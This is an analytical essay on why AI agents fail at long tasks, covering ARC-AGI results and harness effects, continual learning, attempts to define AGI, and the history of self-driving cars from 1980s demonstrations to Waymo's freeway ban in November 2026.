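An agent might fail at a long task because it gradually loses track of the goal, forgets what it has tried or builds on an early mistake. It might also do everything well until it reaches a step it can't do. Splitting the work into short pieces and starting the agent afresh on each can help with the first kind of failure but not the second, because the agent will still fail on the piece that contains the hard step.

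METR's original interpretation was closer to the first. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) stated that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. The records of failed runs partly support this for older models. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from November 2023 and 32 by o1, which OpenAI released a year later. The GPT-4 model kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its failures, and o1 did so in only 2. But o1 gave up too early in 16, compared with 8 for the GPT-4 model. Failures of planning and reasoning were about as common in both. o1 was attempting harder tasks, so the two sets are not directly comparable, but they suggest that developers had largely fixed the problem of agents repeating failed actions.

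The repeated runs in METR's later data are evidence for hard steps. Zhao reports that, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all successes or all failures. About 60% would have been if the runs had been independent. An agent that went off course at random would succeed on some attempts and fail on others. Most of these agents seem to be either able or unable to do a given task, as Cedar was with airline tickets from travel agencies. In another preprint that Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that requiring success in four runs out of four shortened the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, whereas the factor would be 4 if the hazard were constant in every task.

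OpenAI's data also suggest that the kind of step matters. In its November report, agents working alone succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. The gap of 54 percentage points between the highest and lowest rates is much wider than the 11 points between tasks of two to four hours and tasks of four to eight. But some kinds of work may typically take longer than others, and OpenAI's summary doesn't separate the effect of length from that of the kind of work.

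On research tasks, where a better result is always possible, agents also compared best with people when time or money was limited. METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report* compared agents with 61 machine-learning experts on seven such tasks in 2024. The agents did better when both had two hours, but the experts gained more from extra time. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already made 33 times faster since 2024. Each agent could spend up to $10,000. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 when people do the work, and that agents were cheaper than people only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest improvement, about 1.5%.

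This could be a failure to stay on course over a long project, but the volunteers METR interviewed said that most of their own time went into ideas that failed. The agents may therefore lack good ideas, in which case more patience would not help them much. METR's November update fits this explanation. Models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful, a failure that has more to do with the models' judgement than with the length of the task. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the Princeton reliability study, told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

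The evidence therefore suggests that agents fail more because some steps are too hard than because they lose track of the task, at least for recent models on technical work. It is far from conclusive, because both causes can produce the same pattern of failures. An agent that misreads its instructions in the first minute will fail in every run, and this will look like a hard step even if the agent would have corrected itself by rereading the instructions later. The rising hazard Zhao reports, if it is real, would fit with errors accumulating over the run.

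To separate the two, researchers would need to run agents many times on the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping them after one, two and four hours. They could also plant a mistake and record how often the agents find it. Zhao recommends both experiments. If agents fail at the same point in most runs, the remaining work on long tasks is mainly to develop particular skills, some of which may be as hard to develop as the missing memory Birch describes. If they fail at scattered points and seldom find the planted mistake, getting better at recovering from mistakes would let them handle longer tasks of every kind.

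## New situations: whether systems cope with what they have not seen

A step can be too hard for an agent because nothing like it appeared in its training. This can happen in at least three situations. In a rare case, the agent meets an unusual example of something it already handles. In a new combination, it meets familiar parts that it has never handled together. In a task with unknown rules, it has to find out how things work, and sometimes what counts as success, before it can do anything useful.

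Suppose a driverless car comes across a sofa in its lane. This is a rare case: few cars encounter a sofa, but this one has steered around other objects. At the next junction the light is red, a police officer is waving traffic through and a fire engine is reversing towards the car. The car may have handled each of these before, but not all at once, so this is a new combination. It then enters a village where a flood has cut the power and volunteers are directing traffic with coloured paddles, and nobody has written down what the colours mean. A human driver would hang back, see what the other cars do when the green paddle goes up, and copy them.

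The same three kinds of new situation arise in office work. For a clerk who processes expense claims, a claim in Icelandic krónur is a rare case. A claim that is half in krónur, shared with another department and charged to a project that closed last month is a new combination. The third kind arises when her company merges with another and the new head office starts returning some claims without giving a reason. She changes one detail at a time, resubmits them, and works out that claims over a certain amount need a second signature.

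More training examples help with rare cases, though, as with any long tail, the rarer the case, the more examples it takes to cover it. They also help with new combinations if the system learns the parts well enough to join them, as Zheng and colleagues' driving model eventually did in two fairly easy situations. But past expense claims don't contain the rules of the clerk's new head office, which may have come into force last week, so she has to explore and remember what she finds.

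Whether a situation counts as a rare case or a task with unknown rules also depends on the system's training. If the car's developers had trained it on thousands of simulated villages with improvised signals, the paddles would be a rare case. Because developers can anticipate rules and train a system on them, it is hard to test whether the system can discover rules for itself.

### Puzzles without instructions

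The best-known attempt to test whether systems can cope with new situations is ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet argued that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than the skills it already has. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he cofounded, runs the series and describes its history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

In ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require no knowledge beyond basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and people take about 30 seconds on each. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% with a brute-force search through programs built from handwritten pieces. Most approaches stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*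 (2026), a survey. In that year's competition, entries whose models kept training while working on the puzzles scored above 50%, and the best reached 55.5%. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, were the first general-purpose language models to show real ability on the test. Making models larger had not been enough, and in March 2026 models that answered without such reasoning still did poorly.

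ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules or apply them in sequence. Each takes people about five minutes. More than 400 untrained volunteers tried the puzzles to check that people could solve every one. The best entry in the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, scored 24%. Larger commercial models improved quickly on this version too.

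The foundation came to suspect that some of the improvement came from training on similar puzzles rather than from a better ability to solve unfamiliar ones. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct names for the colours in a puzzle, although the prompt gave only numbers and never mentioned ARC-AGI. Its training data had apparently included a lot of ARC-AGI material. The foundation points out that a developer can use a model to generate puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on millions of them. A hidden puzzle that is new to a person may then closely resemble one the model was trained on.

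ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, was the foundation's response. Each task is a small video game on a 64-by-64 grid, with a few keys and the option of clicking on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. To check that the games differed, the designers tested whether one program could solve two of them with at most half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. Most of the games are private and deliberately differ from the 25 public ones.

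The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is easy to misread. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, though six or more finished many of them. So every game is solvable on first sight, but a typical person does not solve them all. The scores also reflect efficiency as well as success. If the median person who finished a level used h actions and the AI used a, the AI's score for that level is

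(h/a)²,

with a cap for levels it finishes faster than people do. An AI that takes twice as many actions scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so an AI that matches people on the first two of five levels and then gets stuck scores 20% for that game.

The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. On September 3, its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% on the private games reserved for testing commercial models, and 99.9% on the same games with a different harness.

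### One model, two scores

A language model has no memory between requests except what the harness sends back to it. The Standard harness sends back notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can continue.

Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticized the foundation's Standard harness for discarding the model's reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest moves once the history grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again at each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. With the two settings enabled, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI also estimated from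 the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48% on those games.

The foundation kept the harness simple partly because of what happened when researchers it hired built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a purpose-built harness and 0% without one. In another game, it scored 0% either way. A purpose-built harness contains its designers' understanding of particular games, so a high score is weak evidence of the model's own ability. But preserved reasoning and compaction contain nothing about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products. The foundation now reports results under both harnesses.

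ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's results at each setting of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points under the Standard harness but less than one with the Provider Adapter. This is likely because Astra spends much of its thinking under the Standard harness on recovering what it has already worked out, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

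The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing models from different companies and for judging how well a model decides what to write down. It is eight times GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the same measure. The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether an AI system can work out unknown rules, because the people it is compared with also kept their train of thought from one move to the next. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this mistake, but its headline gives the model too little credit. With the same kind of memory features, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, so much of the improvement came from the model.

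Under the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, although the foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. Recent models tend either to understand a game and play it about as efficiently as people, or not to understand it at all. But Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the foundation paid its human testers about $18 per completed game.

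These results are strong evidence that AI systems can discover rules by exploring. They don't settle how far the ability extends, because the games are small and predictable, and each has a definite goal that players can recognise when they reach it. If OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, some of the rules would also have been more familiar to it than to the human testers. The foundation says that the result doesn't amount to AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the system impressive but said the key question was how robustly it can model new situations. He expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

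### Learning on the job

ARC-AGI-3 measures learning over a short time. People can finish each game in about 20 minutes, and the model's notes last only until the game ends, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether playing four games helps the model play a fifth. The clerk in the merged company remembers the head office's rules from one day to the next, and after a year she knows hundreds of such things, including many she couldn't list. This ability to keep improving from experience is called continual learning, and most AI systems lack it because their parameters stay fixed after training.

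Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, that language models have not replaced more office work mainly because they don't learn on the job. He had spent many hours trying to get models to help produce his podcast and found them passable at short jobs such as rewriting a transcript, but he could not make them better. A new human assistant may also be mediocre at first, but she learns what he likes, notices her mistakes and keeps improving for months. He compared adjusting a model's instructions after each failure to teaching the saxophone by sending a student away at her first mistake and writing advice for the next student, who has never touched the instrument.

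Patel's point bears on the last-mile claim because an average score can hide this type of fault. An agent that does 80% of a job on its first day may look as if it needs only a few more fixes, even if it lacks the ability to learn on the job that could take a person from 60% to 95% by the third month. Fixes for the remaining 20% would be specific to that one employer.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues tried to measure this and other gaps in one framework. They define AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and weighted them equally. They then scored two OpenAI models on these abilities.

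| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
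| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Continual learning, which they call long-term memory storage, was the only ability on which both models scored zero. They warn that developers can mask the gap by giving a model a very long text to work from, such as all the code of a project. They call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

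The total of 57% doesn't mean that 57% of the work is done, because a point for speed may be far easier to gain than a point for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets excellence in one ability hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues grant this too, and give the example of a system that scores 90% but works as if it had amnesia because it can't store memories. Their project page still listed only these two scores in August 2026, so the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 have no official score.

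One of the co-authors then argued that the missing points were within reach. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sorted advances in AI into three sizes: business-as-usual work, which is steady engineering; standard breakthroughs, such as OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024; and paradigm shifts, which reshape the whole field, as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, did. They judged that business-as-usual work would probably close every gap except continual learning, which needed a standard breakthrough but not a paradigm shift. Hendrycks contributed to the article, but it doesn't represent the views of the other co-authors, who include Marcus.

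Their evidence is mostly recent improvement on the weak points. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later, compared with 88.9% for people. On a test of spatial memory, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%. GPT-5 still invented answers to more than 30% of the questions on a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models did so far less often, which suggests that known methods can reduce the problem. They had no such trend for continual learning. They relied instead on the amount of attention the companies were giving it, and on a remark by Amodei that some ideas close to current ones, such as updating a model's parameters while it works, might be enough.

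Two parts of the argument are weaker than the rest. First, the best models did only slightly better than chance at telling whether a video was physically plausible, and Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary progress to fix this mainly because general improvements tend to help everywhere. Second, they attributed the models' trouble with ARC-AGI puzzles to poor perception of the grids. The foundation's tests of ARC-AGI-3 suggest a different cause, at least for that version. Claude Opus 4.6 could solve some games through the same interface once it had a good strategy, and the largest recorded gain for Astra came from letting it keep its reasoning.

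They attribute 10 of the 43 missing points to continual learning. Measured in points, most of the shortfall therefore resembles Alder's many small faults, and a little under a quarter resembles Birch's missing memory. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

### Research without an answer key

Unlike the games and most of the ability tests, research often has no right answers, and a company that wants to automate research needs to know how agents do without them. One way to find out is to submit agents' papers to conferences, but reviewers are overloaded and their verdicts vary a lot. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) instead used what it calls a shadow evaluation, in which agents were given the central question of a good paper that had not yet been published,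 and the paper's authors graded the result.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They completed all the engineering without human help, which would have been remarkable two years earlier. But they made no substantial progress on either paper's research question, and the original authors rejected both results.

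Two papers are a small sample, and researchers are not neutral judges of a rival attempt at their own question, because they have spent months on one approach and may undervalue another. The study also doesn't show how many human researchers would have made progress on an unfamiliar question in six days. But the researchers know the question better than any reviewer, and the result agrees with METR's finding that none of the tests its models designed were useful. The agents also predate Astra, and results on ARC-AGI-3 had changed completely within six months.

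AI systems have done much better on some previously unanswered mathematical questions. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks. So AI systems can solve some tasks that are entirely new and harder than anything in the two machine-learning papers.

The difference may be how easily answers can be checked. A proof is either valid or not, and a model can practise on millions of problems whose solutions a program can verify. In its paper on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation argued that reasoning models can automate any field if the model knows enough about the subject and the field provides an exact measure of whether an answer is correct. Machine learning research meets only the first condition. An agent can tell whether its code runs, but it has no test for whether an experiment is uninteresting or whether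 it should have asked a different question.

If this is right, novelty is a poor guide to which tasks are hard for AI systems. The clerk doesn't know the rules behind the returned claims, but she learns from head office whether each guess was right, so an agent that can keep notes might do well at this task. Deciding whether the company should simplify its expenses policy might be harder, even though it involves nothing unfamiliar, because nobody will ever mark the answer.

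### Whether one learning ability is missing

Steven Byrnes, who researches how an AI modelled on the brain might work, thinks language models lack something more basic than memory. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that the human brain relies on a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered yet, and that language models will not reach general intelligence without it. People with roughly our brains started with no books or teachers and went on to invent farming, mathematics and science. Language models learned most of what they can do from what those people wrote, so their fluency is weak evidence that they could have worked those things out themselves.

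This explains why, in the results above, agents handle every known technique in a research project but can't find the idea, and models know more than any person but don't improve at a job. It also explains the foundation's observation that current models' reasoning depends on their knowledge of the subject, whereas people can reason about things they know little about.

The best reply is that Byrnes describes language models from when they learned almost entirely by imitation. Developers now also train them by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the cycle double cover proof did not already exist for a model to imitate. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people needed, and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. Both results came from extending existing methods. By September 2026, a better model with a general way of keeping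 its reasoning had nearly reached the top score on ARC-AGI-3, where the score of 0.50% in March could be read as a sign that a basic ability was missing.

The historical comparison is also weaker evidence than it looks, because science was the work of billions of people over thousands of years, most of whom added nothing, and writing preserved what the others found. The equivalent would be a large population of agents sharing notes for a long time, rather than one agent working alone for six days. And if human progress depended so heavily on written records, notes may be a better substitute for continual learning than Patel's example of the saxophone student suggests, at least for knowledge that can be put into words.

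This evidence does not answer Byrnes's strongest argument, because the successes all come from tasks with quick, exact feedback, and no test described here shows an agent improving at one job for months as a person does. The evidence fits Khoja and Hiscott's view a little better than his, because researchers could measure only one of the supposedly missing abilities well, learning the rules of a new environment, and it turned out to need a better model and an existing memory feature. But Khoja and Hiscott's expectation about long-term memory is still a forecast.

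An employer could test whether notes can substitute for continual learning by giving an agent the same job for three months, letting it take notes freely, and comparing its error rate over time with a new employee's. If both rates kept falling, the notes would be working, and companies could close much of the remaining gap by improving the notes. If the agent's errors levelled off in the second week, the problem would look like Birch's. Solving it might take little labour, in which case the last-mile claim would be false, even though its supporters were right that something important was missing.

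## Self-driving cars, from first demonstration to driverless service

Tests of AI agents can show what the agents lack, but not how long the gaps will take to close. People who make the last-mile claim look to the history of self-driving cars for an estimate, because engineers in that field have already done much of the work that followed the first good demonstrations. The estimate depends on which drive counts as the first good demonstration and which service counts as a real deployment, and there are several candidates for each.

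### The first drives

In the 1980s Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University Munich, fitted a five-ton van with cameras and computers. *First‘s in real-time vision with the test vehicle VaMoRs*, a list of the van's milestones, dates its first fully automatic runs to 1986, on a Daimler-Benz test surface at up to 36 km/h. In 1987 the van drove along an empty stretch of Autobahn at 96 km/h, its top speed. A year later it drove on minor roads at night and in rain, and stopped in front of a large obstacle.

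Karpathy begins his history of self-driving demonstrations with a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh in 1986. According to a history by Roos, the university's researchers road-tested a neural network called ALVINN in a converted Army ambulance in 1989.

Daimler-Benz worked with Dickmanns under the European research programme PROMETHEUS. Dickmanns (2021), in *Contributions to Visual Autonomous Driving*, recalls that the car industry's senior managers accepted automatic driving as an official goal only in 1991, after a demonstration near Turin. In the autumn of 1994, two of the project's Mercedes saloons carried guests through ordinary three-lane traffic near Paris at up to 130 km/h. Each could track up to ten other vehicles, five ahead and five behind, according to InsideEVs. The cars also changed lanes by themselves, once the safety driver had checked the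 traffic and switched on the indicator. The most useful sign of another vehicle was the dark area underneath it, and Dickmanns cautions that the system worked only in favourable light and surroundings.

### Two long drives in 1995

In July 1995, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem of Carnegie Mellon crossed the United States in a minivan. Their program, RALPH, found the middle of the lane from painted lines, road edges, ruts and the position of the car ahead. In November, Dickmanns's group drove one of the Mercedes saloons from Munich to a project meeting in Odense, Denmark.

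| | Pittsburgh to San Diego | Munich to Odense |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2,849 miles | About 1,000 miles |
| Share driven automatically | 98% | About 95% |
| What the computer controlled | Steering | Steering, speed and braking |
| What people did | Worked the throttle and brake, and steered where markings were missing or the sun was low | Decided when to change lanes, drove through road works, and watched for distant obstacles at top speed |

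The American figure comes from Automotive IQ's *Top Five*, which counts 2,797 miles of automatic steering. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5* confirms that the researchers handled the throttle and brake, which retellings often omit. The German car did more of the driving, so its lower percentage is the more impressive result.

Neither percentage shows how often the systems failed. The researchers steered for 52 miles of the American trip. If they took over for a mile at a time, the program failed about once every 55 miles, and if they took over for a tenth of a mile at a time, about once every five or six. Carnegie Mellon University's *Look, Ma, No Hands* (2015) mentions that a car fitted out by the supplier Delphi did 99% of its own driving across the country in 2015. By this measure, the field had improved by one percentage point in twenty years.

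Road works caused most of the short, interrupted stretches on the German drive. German road crews paint yellow lines that overrule the white ones, and the two looked the same in the car's black-and-white images. The program stopped, restarted and stopped again until the safety driver took over. On open road, the car drove five stretches of more than 100 km without interruption, the longest about 160 km. *Long distance drive VaMP 1995*, a summary on Dickmanns's website, lists six improvements the group wanted, chiefly that the next system should detect its own errors at every level, from picking out the edges of objects to deciding what to do.

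Pomerleau recalled that his group then predicted fully automatic driving in 10 to 20 years. Daimler later lost interest and cut Dickmanns's funding. Pomerleau and Jochem started a company that sold a version of their program that warned drivers of commercial vehicles when they drifted out of their lane.

### Races and a ride without a driver

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, revived interest with three races for driverless vehicles. In March 2004 it offered $1 million to the fastest team to cover a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert, and the best entry got stuck after a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. In the Urban Challenge of November 2007, vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars on the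 streets of a closed air base. Six of the eleven finalists completed it, and Carnegie Mellon's won. In under four years, driverless vehicles had gone from covering 5% of a desert course to handling junctions, although none had to deal with pedestrians.

Google hired several of the leading competitors and began its own project in 2009. Within about two years, the team met its first target of driving ten 100-mile routes without a person taking over. Karpathy had his perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through ordinary streets in Austin, Texas, in a small Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. This was still a demonstration, since Google chose the place and the day.

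The project became a company, Waymo, in 2016. In October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in part of the Phoenix suburbs. By then, its cars had been driving on public roads for eleven years.

### The Cruise accident

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) writes in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that General Motors' Cruise was the first company to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major American city. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, but it was terrible in the rare case where a person was under the car.

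California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) also lists traffic jams and interference with emergency crews among the reasons the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. Cruise stopped operating everywhere that autumn, and General Motors closed the service in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on it.

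Investors had once valued Cruise at $30 billion. Its closure left Waymo well ahead of every other American operator, so the later history of driverless service in the United States is largely Waymo's.

### What people expected

Brooks has kept a list of 20 forecasts that executives and other prominent figures in the industry had made by 2017. By his count, 18 of them were due by the end of 2025 and none had come true, even late. He doesn't count a car as self-driving if remote staff help it, so a more lenient judge might decide that a few had come true. In a 2019 post, Brooks shared an article listing several forecasts by Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, and one by Chris Urmson, who led Google's project before founding his own company.

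| Forecast | What had happened by then |
|---|---|
| Pomerleau, 1995: fully automatic driving in 10 to 20 years | By 2015, Google had given a blind man a ride alone |
| Musk, 2015: complete autonomy in Teslas by 2017 | Tesla's drivers still had to supervise |
| Musk, 2016: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | No such drive |
| Urmson, at Google: driverless cars so plentiful by 2020 that his son won't need a licence | Waymo opened one service near Phoenix |
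| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas that need no attention from anyone, in 2020 | None |
| Pomerleau, 2015: commercially available in 5 or 10 years | Waymo's service opened in 5 |
| Brooks, 2018: taxis that go to any address in part of a major city, no earlier than 2032 | Waymo had something close in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |

Forecasters erred in both directions. Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for no earlier than 2032, but notes that it depends on human helpers. He was closer on scale, expecting no company to serve 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to prove him wrong.

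Urmson changed his mind, and by 2019 expected driverless cars to spread over 30 to 50 years. In a fuller quotation supplied by a reader of Brooks's post, he also expected small deployments within five years, but people often repeat his remark as if he had put the first driverless cars 30 to 50 years away. The small deployments arrived in one year. His forecast and Pomerleau's second one suggest that by the late 2010s people with long experience could predict the first small service fairly well. They and their colleagues had been much worse at it earlier, and nobody yet knows whether Urmson's 30 to 50 years is right.

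Companies also invested based on their expectations. In 2018 Waymo announced deals for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars. Eight years later, its whole fleet was probably about a twentieth of that combined maximum.

### How long each tenfold improvement took

California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report each year how far the cars drove and how many times the test driver had to take over, known as a disengagement. Dividing disengagements by miles driven gives a failure rate that anyone can track over time. The approximate rates from Google's filings, and later Waymo's, are as follows.

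| Report for | Miles per disengagement | Years per tenfold improvement since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,200 | |
| 2018 | 11,000 | 3 |
| 2020 | 30,000 | 4 |
| 2021 | 8,000 | 7 |
| 2024 | 10,000 | 10 |

The 2024 figure comes second-hand from a commenter in *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, a discussion thread started by calvinfo (2026). Each additional nine of reliability took Waymo three to ten years, depending on where the series ends. Karpathy's rough count at Tesla implies twenty months to two and a half years per nine.

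Waymo's cars almost certainly did not become nearly four times worse between 2020 and 2021. In 2020 the pandemic emptied the streets and cut Waymo's test driving by more than half. In 2021 the company was testing a new generation of cars in San Francisco, which is much harder to drive in than the suburbs where it had started. The reports also cover only test driving. Once a company's cars are good enough to carry the public without a driver, the reports no longer count those miles, and the remaining tests concentrate on whatever the cars still do badly. The figure can therefore stay flat or fall while the cars improve.

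Disengagement rates aren't comparable between companies either, because each company decides which disengagements were necessary enough to report and which streets to test on. In 2024 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, drove about 28,000 miles per disengagement, nearly three times as far as Waymo, though Brooks puts Zoox about two years behind Waymo. Tesla has reported hardly any test miles because it classes its system as driver assistance.

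If any part of the series measures real improvement, it is probably the stretch from 2015 to 2018, when one company was testing in much the same area. Gaining one nine of reliability took about three years then. This is a single observation, from before anyone removed the driver from a commercial service.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo ran driverless rides in 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Outlets count these areas differently: when Waymo opened in Tampa, San Diego and Denver at the start of September, Herger (2026) counted 13 in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* and Compton (2026) counted 14 in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Denver is probably the first of Waymo's driverless areas with regular heavy snow.

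Waymo provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and reported more than 500,000 a week early in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*, which relays TechCrunch. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) calculates from the best public data, published by California's regulator, that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September, about 50% more than a year earlier.

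Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet, but a recall in June 2026 covered nearly 3,900 cars. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California between July and September, 48% of them without a passenger. Californians drive roughly 80 billion miles in three months, so Waymo's cars accounted for about one mile in 2,400. Karpathy's 2025 complaint that the fleets were small and uneconomical was still partly justified a year later.

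### Crashes and other failures

Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Potter attributes both figures to the company. If the figures are right, Waymo's cars are 1.3 nines ahead of human drivers on serious crashes and 0.7 nines ahead on injury crashes, where each nine is a tenfold reduction in the crash rate.

Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, and a fair comparison is difficult. Its cars drive in particular cities, mostly on city streets, and people report minor crashes less reliably than a company that must file a report on each one. Waymo's researchers have published earlier comparisons of this type in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, so other specialists have at least examined the method. The gap is also large enough that it would remain even if the figures were off by a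 good deal. Waymo's cars have not yet driven far enough to compare death rates, because deaths are so rare.

California's regulator counts every contact, however slight. By that measure, Waymo had 201 collisions in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 in the second quarter and the lowest rate in the seven quarters of published data. Part of the drop may reflect the extra driving without passengers, but the rate per ride also fell by about 29%.

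In the same months, the cars kept failing in ways that crash statistics don't capture. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses with their red lights flashing and stop arms out, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The federal road safety agency had begun investigating the problem in October. In May 2026 Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets.

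The longest-running problem is road works, which also stopped Dickmanns's car in 1995, although for a different reason. Waymo began freeway rides in California in November 2025, stopped them the following May after its cars drove into closed work zones, and recalled its fleet in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that the rides resumed in July. On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic.

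California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every market (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company said that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

The ban can be justified despite the safety record, because an average over millions of miles can be excellent while one type of situation remains dangerous, and road workers benefit little from that average. Work zones are a fairly common part of the long tail. Waymo had known about the problem since at least May, had strong reasons to fix it, and could simulate as many work zones as its engineers wanted. Six months later, its cars were still driving into them.

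### The people behind the cars

Waymo's cars have no driver at the wheel, but people support them. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* describes three groups. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote operators look at a car's camera images and give it instructions, such as to ignore a dark traffic light or turn left instead of right. Gig workers, whom Waymo pays around $20 a job through an app, close doors that passengers have left open.

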